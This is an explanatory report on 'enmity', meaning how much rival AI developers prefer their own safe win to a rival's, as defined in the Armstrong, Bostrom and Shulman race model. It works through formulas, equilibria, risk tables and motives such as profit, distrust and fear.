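# How much rival AI developers prefer their own victory over a rival's

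## What enmity between AI developers means

In models of the race to build very powerful AI, enmity measures how bad a developer considers a rival's safe success compared with a catastrophe. A developer with an enmity of 0 does not care who builds the AI first, as long as it is safe, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a catastrophe. The usual definition comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In its model, the risk of catastrophe falls as enmity falls.

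### The competition

A developer is a company or state trying to build such AI before others do. The United States has few developers. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. As Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI. China's developers include the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the start-ups DeepSeek and Zhipu. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models now score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

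The US and Chinese governments describe the contest differently. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), President Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States leads the world in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work) and would oppose any global regulation of it, while Xi Jinping prefers to speak of international cooperation. The two states may not be in the same race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear bent on getting to superintelligence first.

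Precautions slow a company down because its chips, data centres and electricity are limited, and whatever it uses for safety research or serving customers it cannot use to make its models more capable. Gan illustrates the delay with a scenario that runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that puts half its computing power into capability research completes this progression in 18 months, while one that puts in a quarter takes 22.1 months. Gan's inputs are assumptions, not estimates of any real company. For scale, the extra four months are nearly two thirds of the lead that 80,000 Hours attributes to American models.

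Unlike in an ordinary commercial race, a failure by the winner could harm everyone, including the companies that lost. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any company wipes out the stakes of all of them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise studies two firms facing a disaster that permanently ends the profits of both. Developers' choices partly determine how likely such a failure is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of ruin. He writes that the size of the risk depends on how carefully a developer trains a model and whether it is willing to hold the model back when something looks wrong. Each developer therefore has a stake in its rivals' precautions as well as its own.

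### Three outcomes and an equilibrium

The models have three possible outcomes. In a safe win, the developer wins the race and its AI causes no catastrophe. In a safe loss, a rival wins and its AI causes no catastrophe. In a disaster, the winner causes a catastrophe that harms everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same labels for a contest between two states, and adds that some of the winner's benefits might still spill over to the loser of a safe race.

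Armstrong and colleagues let each developer choose a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. A higher *s* slows the developer down, so cutting precautions makes it more likely to win but also makes a win more likely to end in disaster. How a developer weighs these two effects depends on its enmity, which is how much it prefers winning to a rival winning without a disaster.

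The three outcomes leave out many possibilities, including that nobody builds the AI, or that a loser carries on and builds its own system a year later. Disaster need not mean extinction. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the same model fits a catastrophe from which society recovers, provided that the catastrophe takes away every firm's gains, for instance because governments respond by banning the technology completely.

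Each developer's best choice depends on what the others choose, so researchers solve the models for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together. If both are at the first shop, neither gains by leaving, even the one who prefers the other shop. The same holds at the second shop, so there are two equilibria, and the theory does not predict which one the friends will end up in.

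Armstrong and colleagues describe a race in which each team cuts its precautions a little, sees the others do the same, and cuts a little more. The teams stop when they reach an equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its precautions alone. The equilibrium isn't guaranteed to be good for anyone, and every team might prefer that all of them had kept their original precautions.

### The definition and how to calculate it

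To compare risky choices, the models give each outcome a utility, a number for how much it is worth to the developer. They assume that the developer makes the choice with the highest average utility. Armstrong and colleagues give a developer's own safe win a utility of 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity and is assumed to lie between 0 and 1.

A rival's safe win is worth 1 to the developer when *e* = 0, the same as its own safe win, and 0 when *e* = 1, the same as disaster. Bova and colleagues explain an enmity of 0.4 by saying that the firm regards another firm's win as 40% as bad as disaster. This is right but easy to misread, because badness here is measured down from the developer's own safe win. The rival's win is worth 0.6 and may still be a good outcome by ordinary standards.

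Values above 1 are also possible. They describe a developer that hates its rival enough to prefer a disaster to the rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention this case but set it aside.

Nobody thinks about the future on a scale from 0 to 1, so a general formula is useful. It takes any three values, in any unit, as long as the developer ranks its gambles by their average value:

*e* = (value of own safe win − value of rival's safe win) / (value of own safe win − value of disaster)

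The numerator is how much worse a rival's safe win is for the developer than its own safe win. The denominator is how much worse a disaster is than its own safe win. Adding the same amount to all three values, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the fraction. It should not, because neither operation affects which gambles the developer would take.

If a company values its own safe win at 100, a rival's at 60 and a disaster at 0, its enmity is (100 − 60)/(100 − 0), or 0.4. If its leaders then read more about what a disaster could involve and come to value it at −900, with the other values unchanged, its enmity falls to 40/1,000, or 0.04. The table below shows these two cases and a few others, all with invented values.

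| Own safe win | Rival's safe win | Disaster | Enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 60 | −900 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | −50 | 0 | 1.5 |

The drop from 0.4 to 0.04 is probably the least intuitive thing about the definition. The company likes its rival no better and still loses 40 if the rival wins, but it now thinks disaster would be much worse, so the 40 is small by comparison. Similarly, a company that convinces itself the dangers are minor raises its own enmity, even if it has no new quarrel with its rival.

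In the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. They note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to the rest of society. Such a firm would place a lower value on disaster, which makes the formula's denominator larger and the firm's enmity lower.

When enmity *e* is between 0 and 1, it can also be read as the largest risk of disaster that a developer would accept to win itself rather than leave a certain safe win to its rival. Suppose the company in the first example must choose between a certain safe win for its rival, which it values at 60, and a gamble in which it wins unless there is a disaster. At a 40% chance of disaster, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, so the company is indifferent. The company that values disaster at −900 is indifferent at a 4% chance, since 0.96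 × 100 − 0.04 × 900 is also 60.

An enmity of 1 looks extreme because the developer would accept any level of risk. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) in effect uses this value for states, since its model treats decisive defeat by a rival state as no better than nuclear war or disempowerment by misaligned AI. The paper lists this assumption as a limitation and calls it likely unrealistic, because states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs.

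Other models split enmity into its parts. Roussel and colleagues give a safe win the value 1, a safe loss the value 1 − *W* and a catastrophe the value −*C*. *W* is the winner's advantage, how much less a safe loss is worth than a safe win, and *C* is the harm from losing control of the AI. Putting these values into the general formula gives *e* = *W*/(1 + *C*). If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), enmity is 1 when a catastrophe is no worse than losing (*C* = 0) and 0.1 when *C* is 9. So on this measure, enmity can be low even in a winner-takes-all race, provided that both sides think a catastrophe is bad enough.

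Allowing *C* to exceed 1 changes only the notation for these payoffs, although Roussel and colleagues present it as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues' scale already covers disasters far worse than defeat by giving them a low *e*. Keeping *W* and *C* separate is still useful because they can change for different reasons, and a single fraction doesn't show which one changed.

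*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race between states with a "rivalry coefficient", under which a state that pauses loses security if its opponent keeps going. This coefficient is related to enmity but doesn't account for disaster. A positive value shows only that falling behind is harmful, while measuring enmity also requires judging how harmful it is compared with a catastrophe.

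### What the number does not measure

The gamble described above expresses enmity, *e*, as the risk of disaster that a developer would tolerate, not as the risk that exists. A developer with an enmity of 0.4 could believe that the chance of disaster is 1% or 90%. Enmity is also not the chance that the rival wins.

Enmity is also distinct from personal dislike. A chief executive who detests a competitor has low enmity if they think the world would be nearly as well off with the competitor's AI as with their own, while one who likes a competitor can have high enmity because the competitor's success would bankrupt their company. Profit, ideology and spite can all widen the gap between a safe win and a safe loss, and enmity measures only the size of that gap. Worry that a rival will be careless does not count towards enmity, because it is a worry about disaster and the definition concerns a rival's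 *safe* win.

In current debate, enmity is most often confused with who is ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on slowing down, Amodei argues that American companies can slow only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That lead is a fact about capability, which one can try to measure with tests. It affects how likely a safe loss is, while enmity is how bad that loss would be. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and found that no one seemed to have a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian takes this as a sign that the problem is more psychological than technical. That seems right at least in part, since two officials can agree on the lead to the month and still disagree about slowing down because one would find a Chinese success far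 worse than the other would.

### Whose enmity, and towards whom

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other team, though they say in a footnote that it could vary. Enmity surely does vary in practice. A company may dread losing to one competitor but not much mind losing to another, and the feeling need not be mutual.

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Amodei wants outside evaluators inside the companies first, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an extension to authoritarian governments. He also says one reason to build the technology at all is that abstaining might leave it in authoritarian hands. This fits a lower enmity towards OpenAI than towards a Chinese state project. But the order of the steps is weak evidence on its own, since companies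 under one legal system are also easier to bring into negotiations and to check.

Enmity can also differ within a single developer. An employee might value the company's safe win at 100, a competitor's at 95, and disaster at 0, which gives an enmity of 0.05. An investor whose money is all in this company might value the competitor's win at 20, which gives 0.8. An investor with shares in both companies might have an enmity close to the employee's. These numbers are invented, but the tension they illustrate is real. Outlook India notes that Anthropic has filed draft papers for a possible share sale and that xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its work, while the heads of both companies publicly back a slower pace. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* says some readers took Amodei's first essay for marketing ahead of the share sale. It also credits an Anthropic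 researcher's resignation with pushing safety worries into the mainstream.

A single *e* for "Anthropic" or "the United States" therefore stands for the preferences of whoever makes the decision. Roussel and colleagues treat states as single players in their model and list this as a limitation. They note that a governing party in the United States also wants to keep power at the next presidential election, and that what helps it do so may conflict with the country's long-term interest.

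## How enmity changes the risk of disaster in the original race model

In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues (published in *AI & Society* in 2016), lowering enmity never raises the risk of disaster, but how much it reduces the risk depends on what the teams know about one another's abilities. With two teams, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.2 can cut the risk from 50% to zero, or only from 67% to 44%.

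### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses its safety level *s*, and its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level alone.

Suppose one team has a capability of 0.7 and the other 0.5. If both take full precautions, their scores are −0.3 and −0.5, so the stronger team wins and there is no disaster. If the weaker team lowers its safety level to 0.7, its score rises to −0.2 and it wins, but with a 30% chance of disaster.

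μ measures how much skill matters relative to recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, while the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is μ. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team can match a fully careful strongest team by taking no precautions, but if μ is 5, doing so closes only a fifth of the gap. Risk therefore falls as μ rises. Armstrong and colleagues think little can be done to change μ because the technology largely determines it, though they suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gains little.

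Enmity (*e*) increases the value of winning relative to losing. If a team and its rival have the same safety level *s*, the team values its own victory at *s* and the rival's at *s*(1 − *e*), so winning is worth *se* more than losing. When a team considers lowering its safety level, it weighs the extra chance of gaining that amount against the extra danger in races it would have won anyway.

### What the teams choose

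Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know.

With no information, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is worth ε*se*/μ to it. But in the 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

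*s* = μ/(*en*)

Every team takes full precautions if this value is 1 or more, which happens when *e* is at most μ/*n*. With μ = 1, that means an enmity of 0.5 or less for two teams and 0.2 or less for five.

With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Stronger teams take more precautions because they are likely to win anyway, and the most capable team always wins. By cutting its safety level slightly, a team overtakes any rival that is slightly more capable than itself. How many rivals it passes depends on *s*′, the rate at which safety rises with capability, because a high *s*′ bunches the scores together. The gain and the cost balance when *se*(*n* − 1)/(1 − *s*′) = *c*, and the solution is

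*s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one with a capability of 0.3 chooses 0.2.

With public information, every team knows every capability, and only the top two matter. Call their difference in capability Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader then wins at safety level *s*. The follower is indifferent when these are equal, which gives

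*s* = Δ/*e*

again up to a maximum of 1. The leader can be this careful and no more, since at any higher level the follower would find it worthwhile to cut its precautions and win. If the leader is 0.1 ahead and enmity is 0.5, its safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If it is 0.5 ahead, it takes full precautions.

### The risk at different levels of enmity

The overall risk is an average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. With no information it is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if enmity is low enough for full precautions. With private information, the winner is the most capable team, whose capability averages *n*μ/(*n* + 1), so the risk is

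1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

as long as μ is no larger than *en* − *e* + 1. With public information and μ at least as large as *e*, it is

1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*)

For two teams this last formula simplifies to *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²). The table applies the formulas to two and five teams with μ = 1. The last column gives the value the risk approaches as enmity shrinks towards zero.

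| Teams | What they know | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.2 | *e* near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Their own | 67% | 56% | 44% | 33% |
| 2 | Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 19% | 0% |
| 5 | No capabilities | 80% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | Their own | 83% | 72% | 54% | 17% |
| 5 | Everyone's | 83% | 67% | 39% | 0% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows what μ is for AI. At μ = 3, the risk for two teams with private information and an enmity of 0.5 is 8%, not 56%. Comparisons between cells are more informative than the individual values. Armstrong and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that lower enmity makes the race safer. Bova and colleagues use the same formulas to study a pledge to give away the winnings, which works by lowering *e*.

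Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but not always. With private information, only weak teams take large risks, and the strongest team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. But each team also faces more competition and cuts its precautions further. At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas imply that five teams are more dangerous than two when μ is below about 3.8, and safer when it is above. At μ = 1, five teams are safer than two only if enmity is below about 0.09. Gan's model adds up the danger from every lab instead of counting only the winner's. In all the cases calculated, total risk rises with the number of labs, even where each lab slows down. Splitting up developers therefore seems unlikely to make AI safer.

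### Why some risk remains at very low enmity

In the private-information rows of the table, two teams that barely care who wins still have a one in three chance of disaster, which is strange. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss this result, so the explanation here is derived from their formulas.

A team with almost no enmity wants the winner to be careful, whoever wins. Yet at an enmity of 0.01, two teams with μ = 1 each choose a safety level just below their own capability, so all possible scores lie between 0 and 0.01. Suppose a team with a capability of 0.8 raises its safety level by 0.005. It would now lose to any rival with a capability above about 0.3, including rivals with a safety level of only about 0.3. Being slightly more careful would often let a much less careful team win, so the stronger team does not raise its safety level.

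If every team took full precautions, a team would gain by cutting its own only if its capability were below *e*(*n* − 1), which is 0.01 here, so only the weakest 1% of teams would cut. But once they do, slightly stronger teams have to cut as well to avoid losing to them, and the cuts spread gradually to stronger teams. At an enmity of exactly 0, no team gains by cutting first, so full safety by everyone is an equilibrium. The predicted risk can therefore jump from zero to a third when teams go from not caring who wins to caring a tiny amount.

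Goodwill between developers can help even when it is imperfect. The jump depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small its lead, and it disappears when luck also affects who wins.

### Enmity above 1

Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning also extends to enmities above 1, where a developer prefers a disaster to a rival's safe win. The results below are again derived from the model, not reported in the paper.

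With public information, raising enmity above 1 does not increase the risk of disaster. In equilibrium, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e* and the follower's is Δ/*e* − Δ. At *e* = 1, the follower's level is zero, so it has no precautions left to cut and cannot go any faster. The leader can therefore keep its safety level at Δ and still win. For two teams with μ = 1, the risk stays at 67% at any enmity of 1 or more.

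The other two cases have no such limit, because the teams choose their precautions before they know who is ahead. At an enmity of 2, the risk for two teams with μ = 1 is 75% with no information and 78% with private information. Public information is now the safest of the three, at 67%.

That result probably makes public information look better than it is, because a developer that prefers disaster to defeat could do more than build faster. It could sabotage the leader's precautions, or continue its own project after losing and cause a disaster. Neither can happen in the model, where the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

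### Whether knowing more makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues call one of their findings the curse of too much information. For enmities between 0 and 1, teams are always at least as safe when they know nothing about anyone's capability as when they know something. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to take risks.

Once teams know their own capabilities, though, it can be safer for them to know each other's too, especially when enmity is low. With public information, a leader takes full precautions whenever its margin is at least *e*, because a follower that hardly minds losing won't accept much risk of disaster to overtake it. For two teams with μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.2, the margin is large enough in 64% of races. With private information, the leader doesn't know that it has this margin, so it skips some precautions in case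 its rival is strong. Even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only 0.83.

The advantage reverses when skill matters enough. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 3, the risk is 8% with private information and 16% with public information. A high risk with private information requires every team to be weak, which becomes rare quickly as the range of capabilities widens. With public information it only requires the top two to be close. From the 2013 formulas, public information is the riskier of the two for a pair of teams when

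μ > ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²)/(3*e*)

which holds for enmities up to about 0.62. This threshold is 1.67 at an enmity of 0.5 and 2.47 at an enmity of 0.2, so the lower the enmity, the more often openness is the safer choice.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives a stricter version of this condition, with a cube in place of the first square. That version is sufficient but not necessary. At an enmity of 0.5, it requires μ to exceed 2.42, but public information is already riskier at μ = 2, with a 23% risk of disaster compared with 19%.

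Their main contribution is to add luck. Two states compete, and the one with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. How much more likely depends on the race's decisiveness, *m*:

chance that state 1 wins = exp(*m* × score 1)/(exp(*m* × score 1) + exp(*m* × score 2))

If one state's score is 0.1 higher, it wins 62% of the time when *m* is 5 and 99% of the time when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the effect of luck disappears and the model approaches the original.

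Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting precautions raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether public or private information is safer. In their example, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is safer when *m* is below 6 and riskier above it. When the states can see that they are close, each cuts precautions to edge ahead of the other. A little luck makes an edge much less valuable, so both quickly restore their precautions. States that cannot see each other's capabilities respond less to luck, because they are usually further apart and a small change in score is unlikely to decide the race anyway. For a race with no luck, the 2013 formulas give a disaster risk of about 49% with either kind of information at these values, so the harm from public information in this example comes mostly at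 intermediate levels of decisiveness.

Luck also removes the odd floor on risk at low enmity, though Emery-Xu and colleagues don't make this argument. Suppose both states take full precautions and one of them, whose chance of winning is *p*, considers a small cut ε. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, the cut raises its chance of winning by at most *mp*ε. Winning is worth *e* more than losing, so the gain is at most *emp*ε, while the added danger lowers its expected payoff by *p*ε. If *e* is no more than 1/*m*, the cut brings no net gain, and larger cuts are worse still. Full safety is then an equilibrium for strong and weak states alike. At *m* = 5, this holds for any enmity up to 0.2. In the original model *m* is infinite and 1/*m* is zero, so it holds only at an enmity of exactly 0.

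Without luck, *s* = Δ/*e* is not the only equilibrium in the original public-information model. The follower could drop all its precautions, even though it would regret winning that way, and the leader would then have to cut its own to Δ to stay ahead. Neither could do better by changing only its own choice. In the worst such equilibrium, low enmity does not reduce the risk of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that with any amount of luck there is only one equilibrium, which approaches Δ/*e* as the luck disappears. That is a good reason to use the 2013 solution, but the solution relies on followers not making threats they would hate to carry out.

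The historical evidence is less convincing than the mathematics. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on the project and keeping its results secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as rising decisiveness reducing caution. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised its enmity towards Germany.

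They also use the missile race of the 1950s to show how private information can affect a race. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In 1957, the Soviet Union openly demonstrated its progress with the Sputnik satellite. The two countries turned out to be close, and the space race followed. These cases fit the theory's account of why states hurry. They are weaker evidence about disaster risk, because the main danger of the missile race was war between the two sides rather than a technical failure by whichever side finished first.

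Fudenberg and Koh note that AI firms' released models are public while their internal ones are often private. In their model, firms can respond to each other over time, and a longer delay before rivals see a new system makes it harder for the firms to restrain each other. The curse of too much information in the original race model thus arises partly because teams choose only once, so they cannot react to what they see and get none of the benefits of monitoring.

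Knowing a rival's capability also has a different effect from knowing the research behind it. If two teams in the 2013 model have publicly known and equal capabilities, Δ is zero and so is their safety level. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish all their capability findings slow down to the pace they would choose jointly. Because these labs share each new advance, none gains a lead by rushing, whereas equal teams in the 2013 model can still get ahead by cutting precautions. Gan calls immediate, full publication an idealized form of openness, since real releases come late and labs keep some research to themselves.

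### How much depends on the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues present their conclusions as conditional on the results surviving in more realistic models. Several of their simplifications affect what enmity does.

The model assumes that every team has the same enmity. The paper does not work out what happens when enmities differ, but this is easy to do when information is public. The follower decides whether overtaking is worth the danger, so the leader's safety level is its lead, Δ, divided by the *follower's* enmity. The leader's own enmity has no effect, because it would always choose winning at its own safety level over losing to a less careful rival. Even a leader with no enmity can therefore be dangerous if the follower's enmity is high. If the leader is 0.2 ahead, with an enmity of 0.8 against the follower's 0.2, it takes full precautions. If the two enmities are swapped, its safety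 level is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by letting states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. They suggest that autocracies would mind a disaster less, which is equivalent to a higher *e* in the general formula for enmity, and that a democracy would therefore cut more corners when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. Their evidence that autocracies would mind less is that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war, which is a weak basis for predicting how a government would weigh an AI disaster that could kill its own leaders.

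Real developers also make more than one decision. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, in each of which participants choose whether to follow safety procedures. Following them lowers a participant's payoff and slows its progress, while ignoring them more often makes a setback more likely. At least in the basic version, the setback affects only the participant who ignored the procedures. Enmity then matters much less, because a team can carry on after its rival fails, whereas a team in the 2013 model worries about its rival's safety level because it would share in the disaster.

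With many rounds, a large lead may not be reassuring either. In the 2013 model with public information, a larger lead always means more precautions until they are complete. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study states that can wait to deploy a technology until they have learned how to make it safer. If the states are only moderately adversarial, the one that is behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by Stafford and others found that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The original model leaves out the possibility that enmity determines whether a larger lead makes the race safer.

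The original race model assumes a single winner, but teams may share the benefits. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a fixed market in proportion to their speed. If a careless team is one and a half times as fast as a careful one and nobody catches it, the careful team still gets 40% of the benefit. Sharing the market this way reduces the loss from coming second, which reduces enmity.

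The risk also depends on who can cause the disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser run dangerous tests too, so overall safety is a weighted average of both states' safety levels. This makes the race more dangerous because each state's own precautions do less to prevent a disaster, which gives it less reason to take them, and because the loser is often the more reckless of the two. When winner and loser contribute about equally to overall safety, or when the race is very decisive, the risk rises steeply even while enmity is still low, and the two conditions together are worse than either alone. This version seems more realistic than one in which only the winner's safety level counts, since several companies already train and test powerful models side by side.

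Finally, the 2013 model uses a single number for both precaution and delay, so a team can't become safer without becoming slower. Gan treats the shares of computing power that go to capability research and safety research separately. In the baseline scenario, labs at full speed have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every lab puts a quarter of its computing power into safety but keeps racing, the risk falls only to 53.6%. A shared limit on capability research lowers it much further, to 4.1%.

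But under some of Gan's assumptions, slowing down increases the risk. Some of the danger comes from training each stronger system, and some from having a dangerous system in use. Suppose that all of it comes from use, at a rate that depends only on how much safety knowledge has built up, and that this knowledge grows with time regardless of how fast the labs develop AI. Slowing down then only adds months of exposure, which raises the total risk. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the period of rapid progress does, which may well be false. If it is true, a developer with high enmity who rushes to finish could reduce the risk by accident.

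## Profit, distrust, fear and spite as reasons to want to win

The 2013 race model takes each team's enmity as given. Two developers can have the same enmity for different reasons, and the reason determines what would change it. A company that wants the profits from AI might settle for a share of them, but no payment would satisfy a company that thinks its rival is about to cause a catastrophe.

### Six reasons to want to win

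The most ordinary reason is the prize, meaning the revenue or military strength that goes to whoever builds the AI first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how being first can be profitable. A company can protect its product with patents or secrecy, make it costly for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before others do. But coming second also has advantages, such as copying the leader's research and knowing what regulators will require. These sometimes outweigh the advantages of being first, so the prize may be smaller than it looks. A developer that wants only the prize would not mind losing if the winner compensated it enough.

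Distrust is the belief that the rival is less careful, so its victory is more likely to end in disaster. A lab might think that its rival's safety tests would miss a model that deceives its testers. Compensation would not reassure this lab, but an inspector it trusted could. Distrust can make a developer behave as enmity would, although it is not part of enmity.

A developer may also fear what a rival would do with an AI that works as intended. A government might expect a rival state to use such an AI to disable the government's nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats this fear as the main argument for racing, since winning would keep an adversary from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The paper replies that the winner might not gain such an advantage, and that fear of one is an equally good reason to cooperate. Better safety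 tests would not reduce this fear and might increase it by giving the rival a more reliable weapon. Limits on how the rival could use its AI would help, as long as the rival could not later escape them.

Developers can also disagree about what a good future is. One might want everyone to have their own copy of a very powerful AI, while another wants a public body to control the only one. Each could trust the other to be careful and law-abiding and still regard its success as a wasted opportunity. Either would be content to lose to a developer that shared its aims. Bova and colleagues measure something similar, which they call donation enmity. It is how bad a firm finds it, again compared with disaster, when the winner's profits go to agreed good causes. No competitor keeps that money, so a high donation enmity mainly reflects disagreement about how it should be spent.

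Some people want to be ahead for its own sake. A chief executive might want the best model in the world even if the second best would earn just as much. One could distinguish this concern for rank from fear by offering a developer a deal that benefits both it and its rival but benefits the rival more, in a form the rival cannot turn into power over anyone. A developer motivated by fear would accept, while one that cares about rank might not.

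Spite is a willingness to accept a loss in order to make a rival worse off, with no other benefit. A developer would show spite if it bought chips it did not need solely to deprive a competitor that had no chance of catching up. Most apparent spite has another explanation, because hurting a competitor usually also helps the developer's own business. Good evidence of spite would have to come from a case where harming the rival brought the developer no profit, safety or rank.

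A developer could have an enmity above 1 from fear alone, without any spite, if it expected a rival's victory to bring a permanent tyranny that it considered worse than extinction. Spite can also be present at low enmity, as a small part of the developer's preference for winning over losing.

Askell and colleagues analyse companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't believe this. They regard it as a worst case, because other motives, such as wanting to benefit people, should rarely push against responsible development. That seems too optimistic, because a company that cares only about the public still has a reason to cut its own precautions if it thinks a reckless competitor will otherwise win.

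### How distrust acts like enmity

In the 2013 model, a developer with safety level *s*_A values its own win at *s*_A and that of a rival with safety level *s*_B at (1 − *e*)*s*_B. It therefore prefers its own win when

*s*_A > (1 − *e*)*s*_B

The payoffs come from Armstrong and colleagues, but the rule and its results are this report's own. Suppose a developer has a safety level of 0.8 and its rival 0.9, so that the developer's own win is worth 0.8 to it. At an enmity of 0.1, the rival's win is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the developer would slightly prefer to lose. At an enmity of 0.2, the rival's win is worth only 0.72, so the developer would rather win, even though it is twice as likely to cause a disaster.

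With an enmity of zero, the rule becomes *s*_A > *s*_B. A developer that doesn't otherwise care who wins still wants to win if it thinks it is safer than its rival. A company that says it has to lead because it is the most careful is making a claim about safety levels, which could be true or false whatever the company's enmity.

Now suppose the developer believes that its rival is only *k* times as safe as itself, so that *s*_B = *ks*_A. The rival's win is then worth *k*(1 − *e*)*s*_A, compared with *s*_A for its own. The loss as a share of *s*_A is the developer's effective enmity:

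effective enmity = 1 − *k*(1 − *e*)

If *e* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.7, effective enmity is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. Real enmity accounts for 0.1 of this and distrust for the other 0.27. The table gives the result for other values.

| Enmity (*e*) | Rival equally safe (*k* = 1) | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 0.7 | *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
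| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Distrust matters most when developers otherwise get on well. At an enmity of 1 it has no effect, because a developer that considers defeat as bad as disaster has no reason to care how careful its rival is. If a developer thinks its rival is so much safer than itself that *k* exceeds 1/(1 − *e*), effective enmity is negative, and the developer would rather the rival won.

Effective enmity can replace *e* in the 2013 formulas. When capabilities are public, a follower that distrusts the leader values losing at *k*(1 − *e*)*s*, not (1 − *e*)*s*, because it thinks the leader's precautions are only *k* times as effective as its own would be at the same level. If the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety level is then

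*s* = Δ/(1 − *k*(1 − *e*))

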